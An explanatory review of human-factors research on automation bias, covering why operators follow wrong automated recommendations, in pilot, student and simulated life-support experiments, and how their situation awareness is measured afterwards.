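# Why operators follow wrong automated recommendations, and how their situation awareness is measured afterwards

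## What a commission error is and what has to be explained

Airline pilots, control-room operators and doctors do much of their work with automated aids that give warnings, diagnoses or recommended actions. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call it a commission error when an operator follows an aid's wrong recommendation despite available evidence against it. They have tried since the 1990s to find out why trained people make this error, but the causes are hard to identify because quite different lapses lead to the same wrong action.

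*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports an example from an experiment in Berlin, in which engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system kept oxygen, cabin pressure and other conditions within limits automatically until something in it broke. Then an alarm came on, and an automated aid displayed a diagnosis and the corresponding repair. The student could approve the diagnosis at once or first check the system's own readings, each hidden until a mouse click opened it for ten seconds. At the end of the session, the aid displayed a wrong diagnosis. With the fault it named, nitrogen flows at the standard rate, but the actual flow was much lower. A few students opened the nitrogen reading, which showed the low flow, and still sent the repair order that the aid had proposed.

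These students knew enough to catch the mistake. They had spent two practice sessions learning the system and its faults, and the experimenters had warned them that the aid was reliable but not perfect and told them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. Ignorance of the system is therefore a poor explanation, and so is the idea that someone had told them to trust the aid.

### The basic terms

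An error counts as a commission error only if contrary evidence was available. If every gauge reading had been consistent with the wrong diagnosis, the student would have made a reasonable decision on bad information, and that decision would need little explanation.

In an omission error, by contrast, the operator misses a problem because the aid did not report it. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, give the example of a radar operator whose computer highlights targets on the screen. When the computer fails to highlight one, even an experienced operator may miss a target that he would have found without help. The two errors have to be prevented in different ways, because a commission error follows a definite claim that the operator can check when it appears, whereas an omission error occurs while the operator is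 monitoring the screen with no claim or alarm to prompt a check.

Automation bias can produce either error. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka first defined it in *Human Decision Makers and Automated Decision Aids* (1996) as using an aid's output as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias can go unnoticed for months, because an operator who approves every diagnosis without reading it makes no errors until the aid fails.

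Complacency is harder to define. Alberdi and colleagues point out that researchers don't agree on what it is or how to measure it, and that the word implies, without proof, that the operator was contented or lazy. They cite the psychologist Neville Moray, who held that the problem often lies in the design of the automated tool. A narrower definition avoids most of these difficulties. Complacency here means that an operator checks an automated system less than a stated standard requires, whatever the operator's attitude. Manzey and colleagues set such a standard by working out, for every fault in their simulation, which readings the student operators had to open to confirm or reject the diagnosis. The simplest faults required two readings, and the most complex required two readings and two interventions in the system.

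Verification means comparing the aid's recommendation with independent information before acting on it. A computer log can show that an operator obtained the information, but not that they made the comparison. An operator may open every necessary reading and still not verify the recommendation.

### Three explanations for one action

In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick gave two explanations for commission errors. The operator may not look for information that would confirm or refute the aid's advice, or may discount such information in favour of the aid. Manzey and colleagues added a third explanation, that the operator looks at the information without taking it in. Their second experiment was the first to sort individual errors under all three explanations.

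Incomplete checking means that the operator acts before looking at all the information needed to show that the recommendation is wrong. Operators may do this because they are busy rather than careless. The Berlin students also had to record a carbon dioxide value every minute and click on an icon that appeared at random intervals, so every reading they opened took time away from those tasks. Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, whom Alberdi and colleagues cite against the notion of complacency, argue that operators may know that an aid is unreliable and still choose to depend on it because they need their attention for other tasks.

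Looking without seeing means that the operator opens the contradictory information, or even looks directly at it, but does not take it in. A similar effect is inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something in their line of sight because their attention is elsewhere. After checking a long run of correct diagnoses, an operator can keep clicking on the right readings in the right order without thinking about the figures.

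Discounting means that the operator knows the contradictory information and follows the aid all the same. Of the three, this is the only one in which the operator makes a judgement about conflicting evidence, and the judgement may have reasons behind it. The aid has been right every time so far, say, or the gauge may be broken. (A defective sensor was in fact one of the faults that could occur in the Berlin simulation.)

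Each explanation implies something different about the records an investigator can collect, and about what would prevent the next error.

| Explanation | Information opened before acting | What the operator can report afterwards | Remedy that should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete checking | At least one necessary reading left unopened | Nothing reliable about the unopened readings | Quicker access to the readings; a required check before approval; practice with an aid that sometimes fails |
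| Looking without seeing | All necessary readings | Wrong values, or none, for readings that the operator did open | A display that makes the contradiction itself stand out; a step in which the operator enters the value read |
| Discounting | All necessary readings | The correct values, and that they contradict the aid | Information on when the aid is wrong; a clear rule for conflicts between aid and gauge |

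Both kinds of record are necessary. The log distinguishes incomplete checking from the other two explanations, but it can't distinguish those two from each other, because an inattentive student and a student who overrules the gauge may click on exactly the same readings. Questions about the readings can distinguish them. Without a log, however, a wrong answer could also come from a student who never opened the reading.

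The categories can also overlap. Suppose a diagnosis requires four readings, and an operator opens two, sees that one contradicts the aid, and approves the diagnosis anyway. The check was incomplete, but the operator had already seen the decisive evidence and discounted it. A rule that classifies every such case as incomplete checking will therefore understate how often operators discount contradictory evidence.

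The remedies in the table are deduced from the explanations, and a remedy aimed at the wrong cause may achieve nothing. For example, requiring operators to open every reading would not have changed the behaviour of students who had already done so. Alberdi and colleagues make a similar complaint about industry, where designers tend to assume that complacency is the main risk and that training is the natural defence. Their evidence mostly concerns omission errors and comes from software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The software reduced mistakes by some readers on some cases and increased them for other readers on other cases. The harmful effects could occur even in readers who said they mistrusted the tool, so telling those readers to trust it less would not have addressed the cause.

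Researchers disagree about how much training can do. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concludes that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, and that it affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals. Two years later, Manzey and colleagues reported that students who had already seen the aid fail once were less likely to follow it when it failed again. Both findings can be true if experiencing a failure helps more than being warned about failures, and if that experience makes the error rarer without eliminating it.

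The same questions have come up again with artificial intelligence, where a common safeguard is to have a person approve what a system proposes. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias can erode the user's ability to control an AI system meaningfully. They describe people and organisations favouring a system's output even when other information contradicts it. That description fits all three explanations, but the kind of approval step that would be worth having depends on which explanation is right. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list risks to human autonomy among the systemic risks of general-purpose AI in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a survey written with guidance from more than 100 experts.

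### What the operator knew

An investigator has to find out what was in the operator's mind to tell whether they looked at information without seeing it or saw it and discounted it. The operator's knowledge is usually called situation awareness, which covers what they perceive of the current situation, what they understand of it and what they expect to happen next. The engineer Mica Endsley set out these three levels in the 1990s, and the Berlin event includes an example of each.

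- **Perception** is noticing that the nitrogen flow is far below its standard level.
- **Comprehension** is understanding that a flow this low does not fit the fault the aid has named, so that the diagnosis must be wrong.
- **Projection** is expecting that the proposed repair will therefore fix nothing: the repair time of one minute will pass, the warning light will stay red, and the operator will still have to control the system by hand.

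The three explanations do not quite cover a student who reads the nitrogen figure correctly and remembers it, but never connects it with the diagnosis. In terms of the levels, this student has perceived the figure without comprehending what it means. An investigator who asked only for the figure would get the right answer and take the student for someone who had discounted the evidence, although the student had not known there was a conflict to resolve. Manzey and colleagues guarded against this in part by asking about the critical relations between readings as well as which readings the student had opened. They also thought a failure of comprehension unlikely in their experiments, because the students were well trained and the readings unequivocally contradicted the aid. That argument is weaker for doctors and pilots, whose evidence is seldom so clear.

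Some critics think that situation awareness explains nothing. The psychologist John Flach warned in 1995 that the concept becomes circular when investigators infer it from the error it is meant to explain. For example, an investigator might say that an operator sent the wrong order because he had lost situation awareness, then cite the wrong order as proof that he had lost it. Explanations based on complacency can be circular in the same way. The objection holds for many accident reports, but it does not rule out the concept. Investigators need evidence of what the operator knew that is separate from the wrong action, such as the operator's answers to questions about the state of the system.

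Those answers are hard to interpret because the investigator wants to know what the operator knew at the moment of deciding, and any answer comes at some other moment. If the experimenter stops the simulation just after the wrong repair order and asks about the nitrogen flow, the student might say it was at its standard level. The student may have misread the gauge, or may have read it correctly, forgotten the figure within seconds, and inferred an answer from the aid's diagnosis, which he or she still remembers and which is consistent with a standard flow. The record is the same in both cases, so a study that counts the answer as looking without seeing may be counting a lapse of memory. Asking before the decision avoids the forgetting but creates a worse problem, because the question directs the operator to the reading that he or she might have overlooked. Researchers have tried to get closer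 to the moment of decision with freeze probes, which are questions asked while the task is stopped and the displays are hidden, or real-time probes, which are questions asked while the task runs and the displays stay visible. A freeze probe still depends on memory over a short interval, and an operator who faces a real-time probe can look up an answer that he or she did not have a moment before.

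## Airline pilots and the false engine fire warning

Airline pilots know their instruments far better than the students in Berlin knew their system after two practice sessions. Two simulator studies in the 1990s examined whether such experience protects people from following a misleading warning. In both studies, an engine fire warning came on that the other instruments did not support. Many pilots shut down an engine they should have left running, and pilots in the second study later described signs of fire that had never appeared.

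### The wrong engine

*Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991), the first study, began as a comparison of a paper checklist with two electronic versions in a flight simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. With the manual-sensed version, a pilot touched each item on a screen, and the computer then checked whether the crew had completed it. With the automatic-sensed version, the computer checked the state of the aircraft as soon as the pilot called up the list. It showed completed items in green, which left the pilot only the unfinished items and those the computer could not sense. Twelve two-pilot crews from one American airline took part, four with each type of checklist.

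Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, used the same simulation to study how the crews dealt with an engine emergency. Segal (1994), in *Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications*, later reused the videotapes and described the flight in detail. The crew knew before takeoff that there were birds near the end of the runway. After takeoff, an engine fire light came on for nine seconds with an audible warning, and the crew of another aircraft reported hitting birds. There was no other sign of fire, such as a high temperature. However, both engines had lost power, and the right one was producing very little thrust, so a crew that shut down the left engine gave up the better one.

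One of the four crews with paper checklists did this, compared with five of the eight crews with electronic ones. All twelve crews landed safely.

Later accounts give a larger difference than Segal's counts, which come to error rates of 63% with an automated checklist and 25% with a traditional one. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) gives 75% and 25%. The 75% probably refers to the automatic-sensed checklist alone, because a trade press article, Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), gives that figure for crews with "auto-sensing equipment". That would be three of four crews, leaving two of four for the manual-sensed version. The table shows these counts and the average scores, from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), that an experienced pilot who sat in the cockpit during the flights gave the crews.

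| Checklist | Crews that shut down the left engine | Communication and decisions | Workload management | Procedures and aircraft handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 1 of 4 | 3.88 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Manual-sensed | 2 of 4 (inferred) | 3.83 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Automatic-sensed | 3 of 4 (inferred) | 4.3 | 3.75 | 4.2 |

The number of crews that made the error increases by only one with each step of automation. Segal points out that Mosier did not subject the findings to rigorous statistical analysis, and they are weak. Six of the twelve crews made the error. If the type of checklist had made no difference, random assignment would still have put at most one of those six crews in the paper group about 27% of the time.

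The observer's scores also conflict with the count of wrong shutdowns. This expert watched the whole flight and gave the highest marks to the crews that probably made the error most often. Those crews finished some of the routine checklists faster, which may have made them look better organised.

It is also doubtful that this was strictly a commission error. Jovchevski and colleagues write that the automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Segal describes no such advice. In his account, the checklists tracked the steps in a procedure, and the crew had to work out what was wrong with the engines. The misleading warning came from the fire light, which was the same for all twelve crews. If the checklists had an effect, they probably changed how much the crews looked at before acting.

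Mosier, Palmer and Degani similarly concluded that crews gather less information when a checklist encourages them to rely on its own indication of the aircraft's state instead of the aircraft's instruments. This suggests incomplete checking, as does the observation that the crews that kept both engines running had discussed more information about the aircraft's state. But Mosier analysed only what the pilots said, so her data would not show whether a pilot had silently read an engine gauge. The short discussions may also have resulted from the decision, because a crew that has already settled on a shutdown has less to discuss. Later, in *Automation*, Skitka modelled written scenarios on the event and made the automated and other evidence equally prominent in them.

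### A fire message that nothing else supported

The second study came closer to a textbook commission error. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which electronic screens have replaced most of the traditional dials. According to Aviation Today, the pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400, including EICAS, the system that shows engine readings and alerts the crew to faults. As the pilots prepared for the flights, the experimenters reminded them that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. EICAS then gave a false fire warning.

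Nearly all of the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire after the flight, they answered that an EICAS message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that leaving the engine running would be safer without further signs. They therefore knew the rule they had just broken, and the experimenters had reminded them of what they needed to apply it.

It is harder to say how much of this was due to automation. Pilots learn to shut down a burning engine as a drill so that they do not have to deliberate in an emergency. They also see many engine fires in simulator training, so a fire message in a simulator is easy to believe. An unnecessary shutdown may seem less dangerous than an uncontrolled fire. The pilots' own answers are evidence against this last explanation, since they judged the shutdown to be the less safe choice, but they were not under time pressure when they answered.

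The 1992 study gives some support to the idea that drills are part of the cause. Mosier and colleagues compared crews who worked from a checklist with crews who worked from memory, and concluded that working from memory also discourages people from gathering information. If that is right, a well-practised response can shorten the search for evidence even when there is no automated aid. An experiment could separate the effect of drills from that of automation by having a person, such as a cabin crew member, give some pilots the same false report. If those pilots checked the other indicators before acting, the automated source would be the more likely cause.

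The pilots may also have had a reason to defer to the display. Aviation Today suggests that a pilot who has not been following events closely may doubt himself before he doubts the equipment. He would then discount the absence of other signs of fire because he assumed he had missed them.

### Accountability and time pressure

Mosier and colleagues also varied how accountable the pilots were for their performance, on the theory that people who expect to justify their decisions will check more carefully. This had no significant effect. But when the researchers later grouped the pilots by how accountable they said they felt, those who felt responsible for their performance and for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it against other cues, and they made fewer errors.

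In *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, Mosier (2009) takes this as a sign that accountability encourages more analytical thinking. The data support a weaker claim. The researchers did not manipulate how accountable the pilots felt, so careful pilots may simply be more likely both to feel responsible and to check their instruments. Pilots who had just flown well may also have been more willing to call themselves accountable. And because virtually every pilot shut down the engine, the accountable ones must have avoided most of their errors at other points in the flight, so we can learn little from the finding about who resists a false fire message.

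Jovchevski and colleagues note that the more experienced pilots in the 1998 study were more prone to omission errors than the less experienced ones.

Mosier and four colleagues published stronger evidence on checking in 2007, in an experiment on how pilots search for information when diagnosing a problem. As Mosier summarises it, pilots who met conflicting indications took longer to reach a diagnosis, looked at more information and double-checked more of it. Under time pressure, pilots searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses. Pilots therefore do not routinely dismiss a conflict once they have noticed it. Time pressure could also explain how pilots responded to the false engine fire warning, because a fire message puts the crew in a hurry, and they may act before reaching the gauge that would have revealed the conflict. This explanation is an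 inference from one experiment to another, since the 2007 findings concern diagnosis in general.

### Signs of fire that had never appeared

When the pilots in the 1998 study explained their decisions, they tended to remember cues that they would have expected to accompany a fire but that the simulator had never shown. Mosier calls this phantom memory. The pilots said they had shut down the engine because several of these cues had confirmed the fire.

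These false memories help explain the questionnaire answers. A pilot who wrongly believes he saw other signs of fire can sincerely say that an EICAS message alone is not enough, because he does not realize that he acted on the message alone.

It is difficult to tell from a debriefing when the pilot began to think the engine temperature was high, because he would give the same answer with the same confidence whether he misperceived the display during the flight or formed the memory later. He may have glanced at a normal temperature and taken it for a high one because he expected it to be high. Mosier favours this interpretation, arguing that experience can lead pilots to see what they expect instead of what is there, so that they miss a contradiction even with the evidence in front of them. But he may also have filled in the evidence when someone asked him what he saw, because he knows that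 he shut down the engine and that a competent pilot does so only with supporting evidence.

How the error is classified depends on which account is correct. If the pilot misread the gauge during the flight, he looked without seeing. If he rebuilt the memory afterwards, the error could have been of any kind. He may never have looked beyond the EICAS message, and later remembered the readings that normally go with a fire. He may even have read the temperature correctly, trusted the message over the gauge, and come to remember a high temperature once he had to explain himself. A wrong answer in a debriefing therefore does not rule out discounting. This also applies when the false report is reassuring, as when operators in a later experiment reported an abnormal reading as normal.

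Questioning pilots who had left the engine running could help find the cause of the false memories. These pilots would have seen the same message and had the same reasons to expect other signs of fire, but no shutdown to justify. If they also remembered a high temperature, expectation alone would be enough to explain the false memories. If only the pilots who had shut down the engine remembered one, the need to justify the shutdown would be the more likely cause. This comparison was not possible in the 1998 study because hardly any pilots had left the engine running.

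In *Air crews and automation bias* (2001), Mosier, Skitka, Dunbar and McDonnell examined whether professional crews are protected by having a second pilot, who would also have to make the mistake. According to Mosier's later account, pilots in these crews also had phantom memories and again used them to justify shutting down the engine. This fits the conclusion of Parasuraman and Manzey's review that working in a team does not protect people from automation bias.

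Two pilots who agree in a debriefing do not necessarily provide independent evidence. They have flown together and talked about the emergency, and one pilot's mistaken remark can become part of what the other remembers. Recordings of their cockpit conversation would help more than their agreement. If a pilot says before the shutdown that the temperature is high, the mistake came before the shutdown and cannot be a later justification of it. But a pilot who says nothing about the temperature may still have misread it.

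## Student experiments on not checking versus discounting

Skitka and her colleagues, including Mosier, tested students on a simple computer task they had just learned, which avoided the influence of pilots' drills and expectations. The experimenters also told the students which source to believe if two disagreed. The students still followed the automated aid's wrong recommendations about two times in three.

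### The flight task

Skitka describes the task in her final report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes, using a NASA program that imitates an airline pilot's monitoring and tracking work. In the top right of the screen, the student used a joystick to keep a marker lined up with a moving circle, which needed constant attention. Below that was a map, and the student had to press a red or blue button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint of that colour. The lower left held four gauges. If one went into its red zone, the student had to press the button for that gauge, and if three did so together, the student had to press a reset button.

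Half of the students also had an automated aid, which displayed messages in the top left announcing events and telling the student what to do about them. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could miss events or give wrong directives, but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong directive for another six. For example, when three gauges were in the red and the student should have pressed reset, the aid might name a different button.

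Students with the aid made an average of 3.92 commission errors out of a possible six. One of the 39 students in the analysis made none, and nine (23.1%) made all six. Students with the aid also missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

Skitka writes that students with the aid were 65% accurate on the missed events, but 2.44 misses in six is an accuracy of 59%. She probably gave the commission error rate by mistake. Aviation Today's account of *Does automation bias decision-making?*, the 1999 paper in which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the experiment, gives error rates of 65% for wrong directives and 41% for missed events. These match the averages in the NASA report, which are 3.92 and 2.44 out of six.

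Students with the aid still did better than students without it, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events rather than 83.68. Someone who obeyed every message and ignored the gauges and the map would have scored 88, more than the average student without the aid. The students' own monitoring therefore added almost nothing to the aid's performance. This gives students a reason to save themselves the effort of checking, but not to follow the aid after seeing a gauge contradict it, because they knew the gauge was right.

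The students didn't overestimate the aid's accuracy either. Its directives were correct 94% of the time, and the students' average estimate was about 82%, so overestimation can't explain their average error rate. Students who thought the aid was wrong more often did tend to follow fewer of its wrong directives. In Skitka's table, the correlation between commission errors and the share of directives that a student estimated to be wrong is −0.44. Her text contradicts this by stating that the students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors. The correlation may not mean that students' opinions of the aid affected their errors, because they gave their estimates at the end, and those who had caught more of the wrong directives had more reason to think that many were wrong.

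Aviation Today lists several explanations for the results. People like to save mental effort, they work less hard and feel less responsible when they share a task, and they defer to computers as authorities. Saving effort or sharing responsibility would lead to incomplete checking, while deference could lead students to discount a gauge they had read. The questionnaire gives some support to the explanation based on shared responsibility. Commission errors correlated at 0.66 with agreement that the aid had let the student "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and waypoints. But students who had stopped looking at the gauges might have agreed simply because the statement described what they did.

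The button presses can't show whether students failed to check the gauges or checked them and discounted the readings. The gauges were always on the screen, directly below the aid's messages, so a student could check a directive by glancing at them, and the computer would not record it.

### Training, a second person and a reminder

In a second experiment with the same task, Skitka tried several ways of preventing the errors. She tested 144 students, 48 of them alone and the rest in pairs. In each pair, one student was the pilot, who did the tracking and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for watching the instruments and also had 75 multiplication problems to work through.

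The experimenters trained three groups of students differently. They told students in the first group that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and the map, and students in the second that they had to. They told the third group to verify every directive and also taught them about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of all the students saw the word "Verify" next to each directive.

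| Training | Average commission errors out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Told that they could verify | 3.84 |
| Told that they must verify | 3.31 |
| Taught about the errors and told to verify | 2.59 |

Only teaching students about the errors made a statistically significant difference, and those students still followed more than two in five of the wrong directives. Skitka concluded that ordering students to verify had no effect. That conclusion is too strong. With only about 32 individuals or pairs in each training group, the gap of half an error between the first two groups could be chance or a modest benefit.

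Neither a second person nor the "Verify" prompt had a detectable effect. Skitka et al. (2000) published the comparison of pairs with individuals in *Automation bias and errors*. The co-pilots' arithmetic may help explain the result for pairs, since it took up some of the attention that a second person was meant to add. The prompt appeared beside both correct and incorrect directives, so it did not help students tell when a check would be worth the effort.

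The training reduced commission errors but not omission errors, which fits poorly with Skitka's view that both come from a lack of vigilance. If the training had made students more watchful in general, they should have missed fewer events too. A directive may remind a trained student to check at a particular moment, whereas noticing an unannounced event requires watching the gauges all the time. The training may instead have made students less willing to side with the aid when it disagreed with the gauges, which would reduce discounting but not omission errors. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it did not record where the students looked.

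### Taking away the need to check

Skitka then used written scenarios to try to separate incomplete checking from discounting. She reasoned that operators who follow a wrong aid because they discount other evidence should still favour the aid when shown that evidence. If the preference disappears, the errors in the flight task must have come from a failure to check.

The first scenario, modelled on the 1992 checklist study, asked 70 students to imagine that they were flying an airliner with two engines. They hear a bang and smell smoke. The computer reports that engine 1 is on fire and recommends turning it off, but the gauges indicate that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. The experimenters first checked that each student understood what both sources were recommending. The student then made 18 choices between the engines, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and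 the gauges and an airport either near or far away. Each source was correct 90%, 80% or 50% of the time. (Skitka gives the highest level as 99% in some passages.)

Each choice scored +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. Every combination of reliabilities appeared, so a student with no preference for either source would average zero. Skitka used the same scoring for two other scenarios, about a car and a nuclear power plant.

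| Scenario | Students | Average score | Standard deviation | Distribution of individual averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 70 | 0.01 | 0.35 | Two peaks, at −0.33 and 0.33 |
| Car | 69 | −0.01 | 0.51 | Closer to a bell curve, with more students near zero |
| Nuclear plant | 61 | 0.04 | 0.63 | Almost flat from −1 to 1 |

None of the averages differed meaningfully from zero. Skitka inferred that the students in the flight task had failed to check the gauges before acting, rather than noticing them and discounting them. She considered this good news because she thought discounting would be very hard to correct, whereas designers could address a failure to check by making the other information more prominent.

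The two peaks in the airplane scenario suggest that the average of zero hid opposite preferences. Skitka took them as evidence that some people systematically prefer automated information and others prefer gauges. The positions of the peaks suggest a milder preference, which may have mattered only when the computer and the gauges were equally reliable. They were equally reliable in six of the 18 choices. In the other twelve, the computer was more reliable six times and the gauges six times, so a student who always chose the better source would score zero on those twelve. If this student also sided with the computer in all six ties, the average across all 18 choices would be 6/18, or 0.33. Siding with the gauges in every tie would give −0.33.

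Other patterns of answers could produce the same averages, but this one agrees with Skitka's finding that the great majority of students followed the more reliable source when the two differed. Choosing the computer when the two tied was not an error. The split is therefore weak evidence for a hidden group of students who discounted better information.

There is no sign of such a group in the personality tests either. Students who followed the computer more often were slightly more closed-minded in the airplane scenario, less tolerant of ambiguity in the car scenario and fonder of order in the nuclear one. Each correlation was about 0.26, but the trait was different each time, as might happen by chance when researchers test many traits. Skitka concluded that no individual difference was consistent across the scenarios.

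### Whether the inference holds

The airplane scenario shows that people who understand a conflict, and know which source is better, usually choose the better source. To apply this result to the flight task, Skitka had to assume that the students either failed to check or discounted what they found. But a student may also look at a gauge without taking in what it shows. The scenario ruled this out too, because the experimenters made sure every student understood both recommendations before choosing. If the aid's advantage disappears under those conditions, the original errors could have come from incomplete checking or from failing to take in what the gauges showed.

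The written scenario also changed more than the availability of the evidence. Students had no moving circle to track and no gauge that reset after ten seconds. They read the reliabilities as percentages, side by side, and answered the same question 18 times with different numbers, which made it easy to work out a rule and apply it throughout. In the flight task, a student who noticed a conflict had to decide quickly whether the aid was wrong or the gauge had been misread. Someone might discount a gauge under those conditions but not on paper. The students with the written scenario had also never used the computer they were judging, so they had not seen the long run of correct messages that might lead an operator to trust it when a gauge disagreed.

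Other work by Skitka's group gives more reason to think that discounting plays a part. Jovchevski and colleagues report that in one of their earlier studies, a belief in the superior authority of computers strongly predicted whether people followed a recommendation that contradicted the available information. That information was easy to obtain, so people needed little vigilance. In the later work, where information was harder to obtain, the relationship was weaker, and Skitka's group argued that attention and effort mattered more. If so, the main cause depends on how hard the evidence is to reach. The effect of such beliefs would probably appear in the written scenarios, but Skitka measured general personality traits there, not the students' views of computers.

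Incomplete checking could still plausibly explain many of the errors in the flight task, because the tracking took so much attention. The scenarios make it less likely that students had a general habit of ranking a computer above a better gauge. But the scenarios can't show how often students in the flight task saw the gauge and followed the aid anyway. Manzey and colleagues later described operators who made the error even after checking everything necessary.

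### A preference for action

Another possible explanation for the flight task results, unrelated to trust in automation, is that students preferred acting to waiting when in doubt. The aid's wrong directives always told them to do something, whereas the gauges often implied that they should do nothing. A student with this preference would follow such a directive whether it came from a computer, a gauge or another person. The airplane scenario could not test this explanation because both sources recommended shutting down an engine. Skitka designed the other two scenarios to test it.

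In the car scenario, students imagined driving home late at night. For half of them, the car's computer warned that the engine was overheating and told them to stop, while the gauges were normal. For the other half, the gauges showed overheating and the computer detected no problem. Students tended to side with whichever source implied they should stop. This preference was strongest when the two sources were equally reliable, but it also affected most of the choices in which one was more reliable.

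However, the students' preference depended on the risk of stopping. They favoured stopping when they were in a safe neighbourhood but showed no overall preference when they were in a dangerous one.

The nuclear scenario varied the risk of doing nothing. Students had to decide whether to shut down a reactor when the computer and the gauges disagreed about whether it was overheating. A shutdown would cut off electricity to thousands of residents for hours. In some choices, leaving an overheating reactor on could also release radioactivity.

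The average score was 0.36 when the computer recommended the shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges indicated it. Students therefore chose the shutdown in about 68% of choices in the first case and 69% in the second. Because the two scores have opposite signs, they offset each other in the overall average of 0.04. The source of the recommendation made almost no difference to students' choices, but the recommended action made a large one, especially when people's health was at risk.

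This result supports Skitka's claim that students did not favour the computer's advice because it came from a computer. But it also shows that people sometimes discount contradictory evidence. The students who shut down the reactor on the computer's advice had just read that the temperature and coolant gauges were normal. Skitka's scoring was designed to detect a preference for automated sources, so it does not detect discounting done out of caution.

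Such caution can be reasonable. Suppose that the computer is right 80% of the time and the gauges 90%, that their errors are independent, and that the reactor was beforehand as likely as not to be overheating. If only the computer reports overheating, the odds that it is right are 0.8 × 0.1 to 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.08 to 0.18, which is a probability of about 31%. The gauges are more likely to be right, but few people would accept a 31% chance of a radioactive release to avoid a few hours without power. The probability would be much lower for a real reactor, which seldom overheats, but the best action still need not depend only on which diagnosis is most likely. Skitka treats acting on the less reliable source as a bias, but here it may be sensible because a release would be much worse than a power loss.

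Students had less reason to act out of caution in the flight task. The experimenters had told them that the gauges were always right, so an unnecessary button press gave them no protection. Some of the wrong directives also named one button when the gauges required a different one. A general preference for action can't explain those errors, because the student had to press a button either way. Skitka does not report these errors separately from those in which the correct response was to do nothing, so the results don't show how much of the problem a preference for action could explain.

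As a rough comparison, students made errors on 65% of events when the aid told them to take a wrong action, and on 41% when it stayed silent about an event that required action. A preference for action would produce a gap in this direction, but the gap could also arise because messages attract more attention than silence. Skitka also scored the events the aid missed more leniently, counting any button press as noticing the event. A fairer test would have the aid report that a gauge was normal while it was in the red, so that the wrong message recommended doing nothing. Skitka suggested repeating the work on action in the flight task or a full simulator.

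## Logs of what operators checked in a simulated life-support system

In Skitka's flight task the gauges were always on the screen, so nobody could tell whether a student had looked at one before following the aid's advice. The Berlin simulation hides its readings until the operator clicks on them, and it logs every click. In experiments with this simulation, many commission errors resulted from incomplete checking, but some operators opened every reading they needed and still followed a wrong diagnosis.

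### From alarm to repair order

The simulation is called AutoCAMS. It descends from a program that the psychologist Robert Hockey and his colleagues developed to study how stress affects complex work. It has five subsystems, which control oxygen, nitrogen (and with it the cabin pressure), carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. In the version that Manzey and colleagues used, nine different faults can occur, all of them in the oxygen or nitrogen subsystem. A valve may leak, for example, or become blocked or stuck open. A fault runs through these steps:

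1. A master alarm comes on, and a counter starts to show how long the fault has lasted.
2. The aid displays a diagnosis. Some versions of the aid also list the actions to take, and the most automated version carries them out if the operator approves.
3. The operator can open tank levels, flow readings and graphs of recent values.
4. The operator sends a repair order. The repair takes 60 seconds, and unless the aid does this too, the operator has to control the faulty subsystem by hand in the meantime.
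5. If the order was right, the alarm turns green and the system runs itself again. If it was wrong, the alarm stays red and the operator has to continue by hand until a correct repair is complete.

Each fault has its own pattern of symptoms, so an operator who knows the system can work out which readings would confirm or refute a diagnosis. The experimenters can see from the log which readings the operator opened before sending the order.

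Hiding the readings makes the log possible, but it also makes checking more work than in a control room where most gauges are always in view. Operators may therefore check less in AutoCAMS than they would at work. However, a click is deliberate, so it is better evidence than a passing glance that someone meant to check.

### When is a check adequate?

Manzey and colleagues measure checking with a verification score, which is the share of necessary readings that the operator opened. If a diagnosis requires four readings and the operator opens three, the score is 0.75. Only clicks between the alarm and the first repair order count. For the most complex faults, the score also includes necessary interventions in the system, so an operator who opens both necessary readings but makes neither of the two interventions scores 0.5.

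An operator who checked three of the four readings scored 0.75, regardless of which one was left out. That operator could not have noticed the error if the unchecked reading was the only one that contradicted the aid, but had the decisive evidence on the screen if the contradiction was in one of the other three.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki proposed comparing operators with a standard. They argued in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove complacency, because an operator with several things to watch can't watch all of them at once, and even the best possible schedule of checks will miss some failures. An investigator therefore has to say how much checking would have been enough before calling an operator complacent.

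In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues counted how many of the readings necessary for judging a diagnosis students opened, and also how many of a larger set of relevant readings, which were useful but not essential. Over three blocks of work with a reliable aid, students opened fewer and fewer of the relevant readings but just as many of the necessary ones. A total click count would have suggested growing complacency, when the students had mostly learned which checks they could skip.

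Whether even a necessary check is worth making depends on what it costs. Let *r* be the share of diagnoses that the aid gets right, *L* the loss from following a wrong one, *c* the chance that a check catches the error, and *k* the cost of the check. If a check never leads the operator to reject a correct diagnosis, it pays when

(1 − *r*) × *c* × *L* > *k*.

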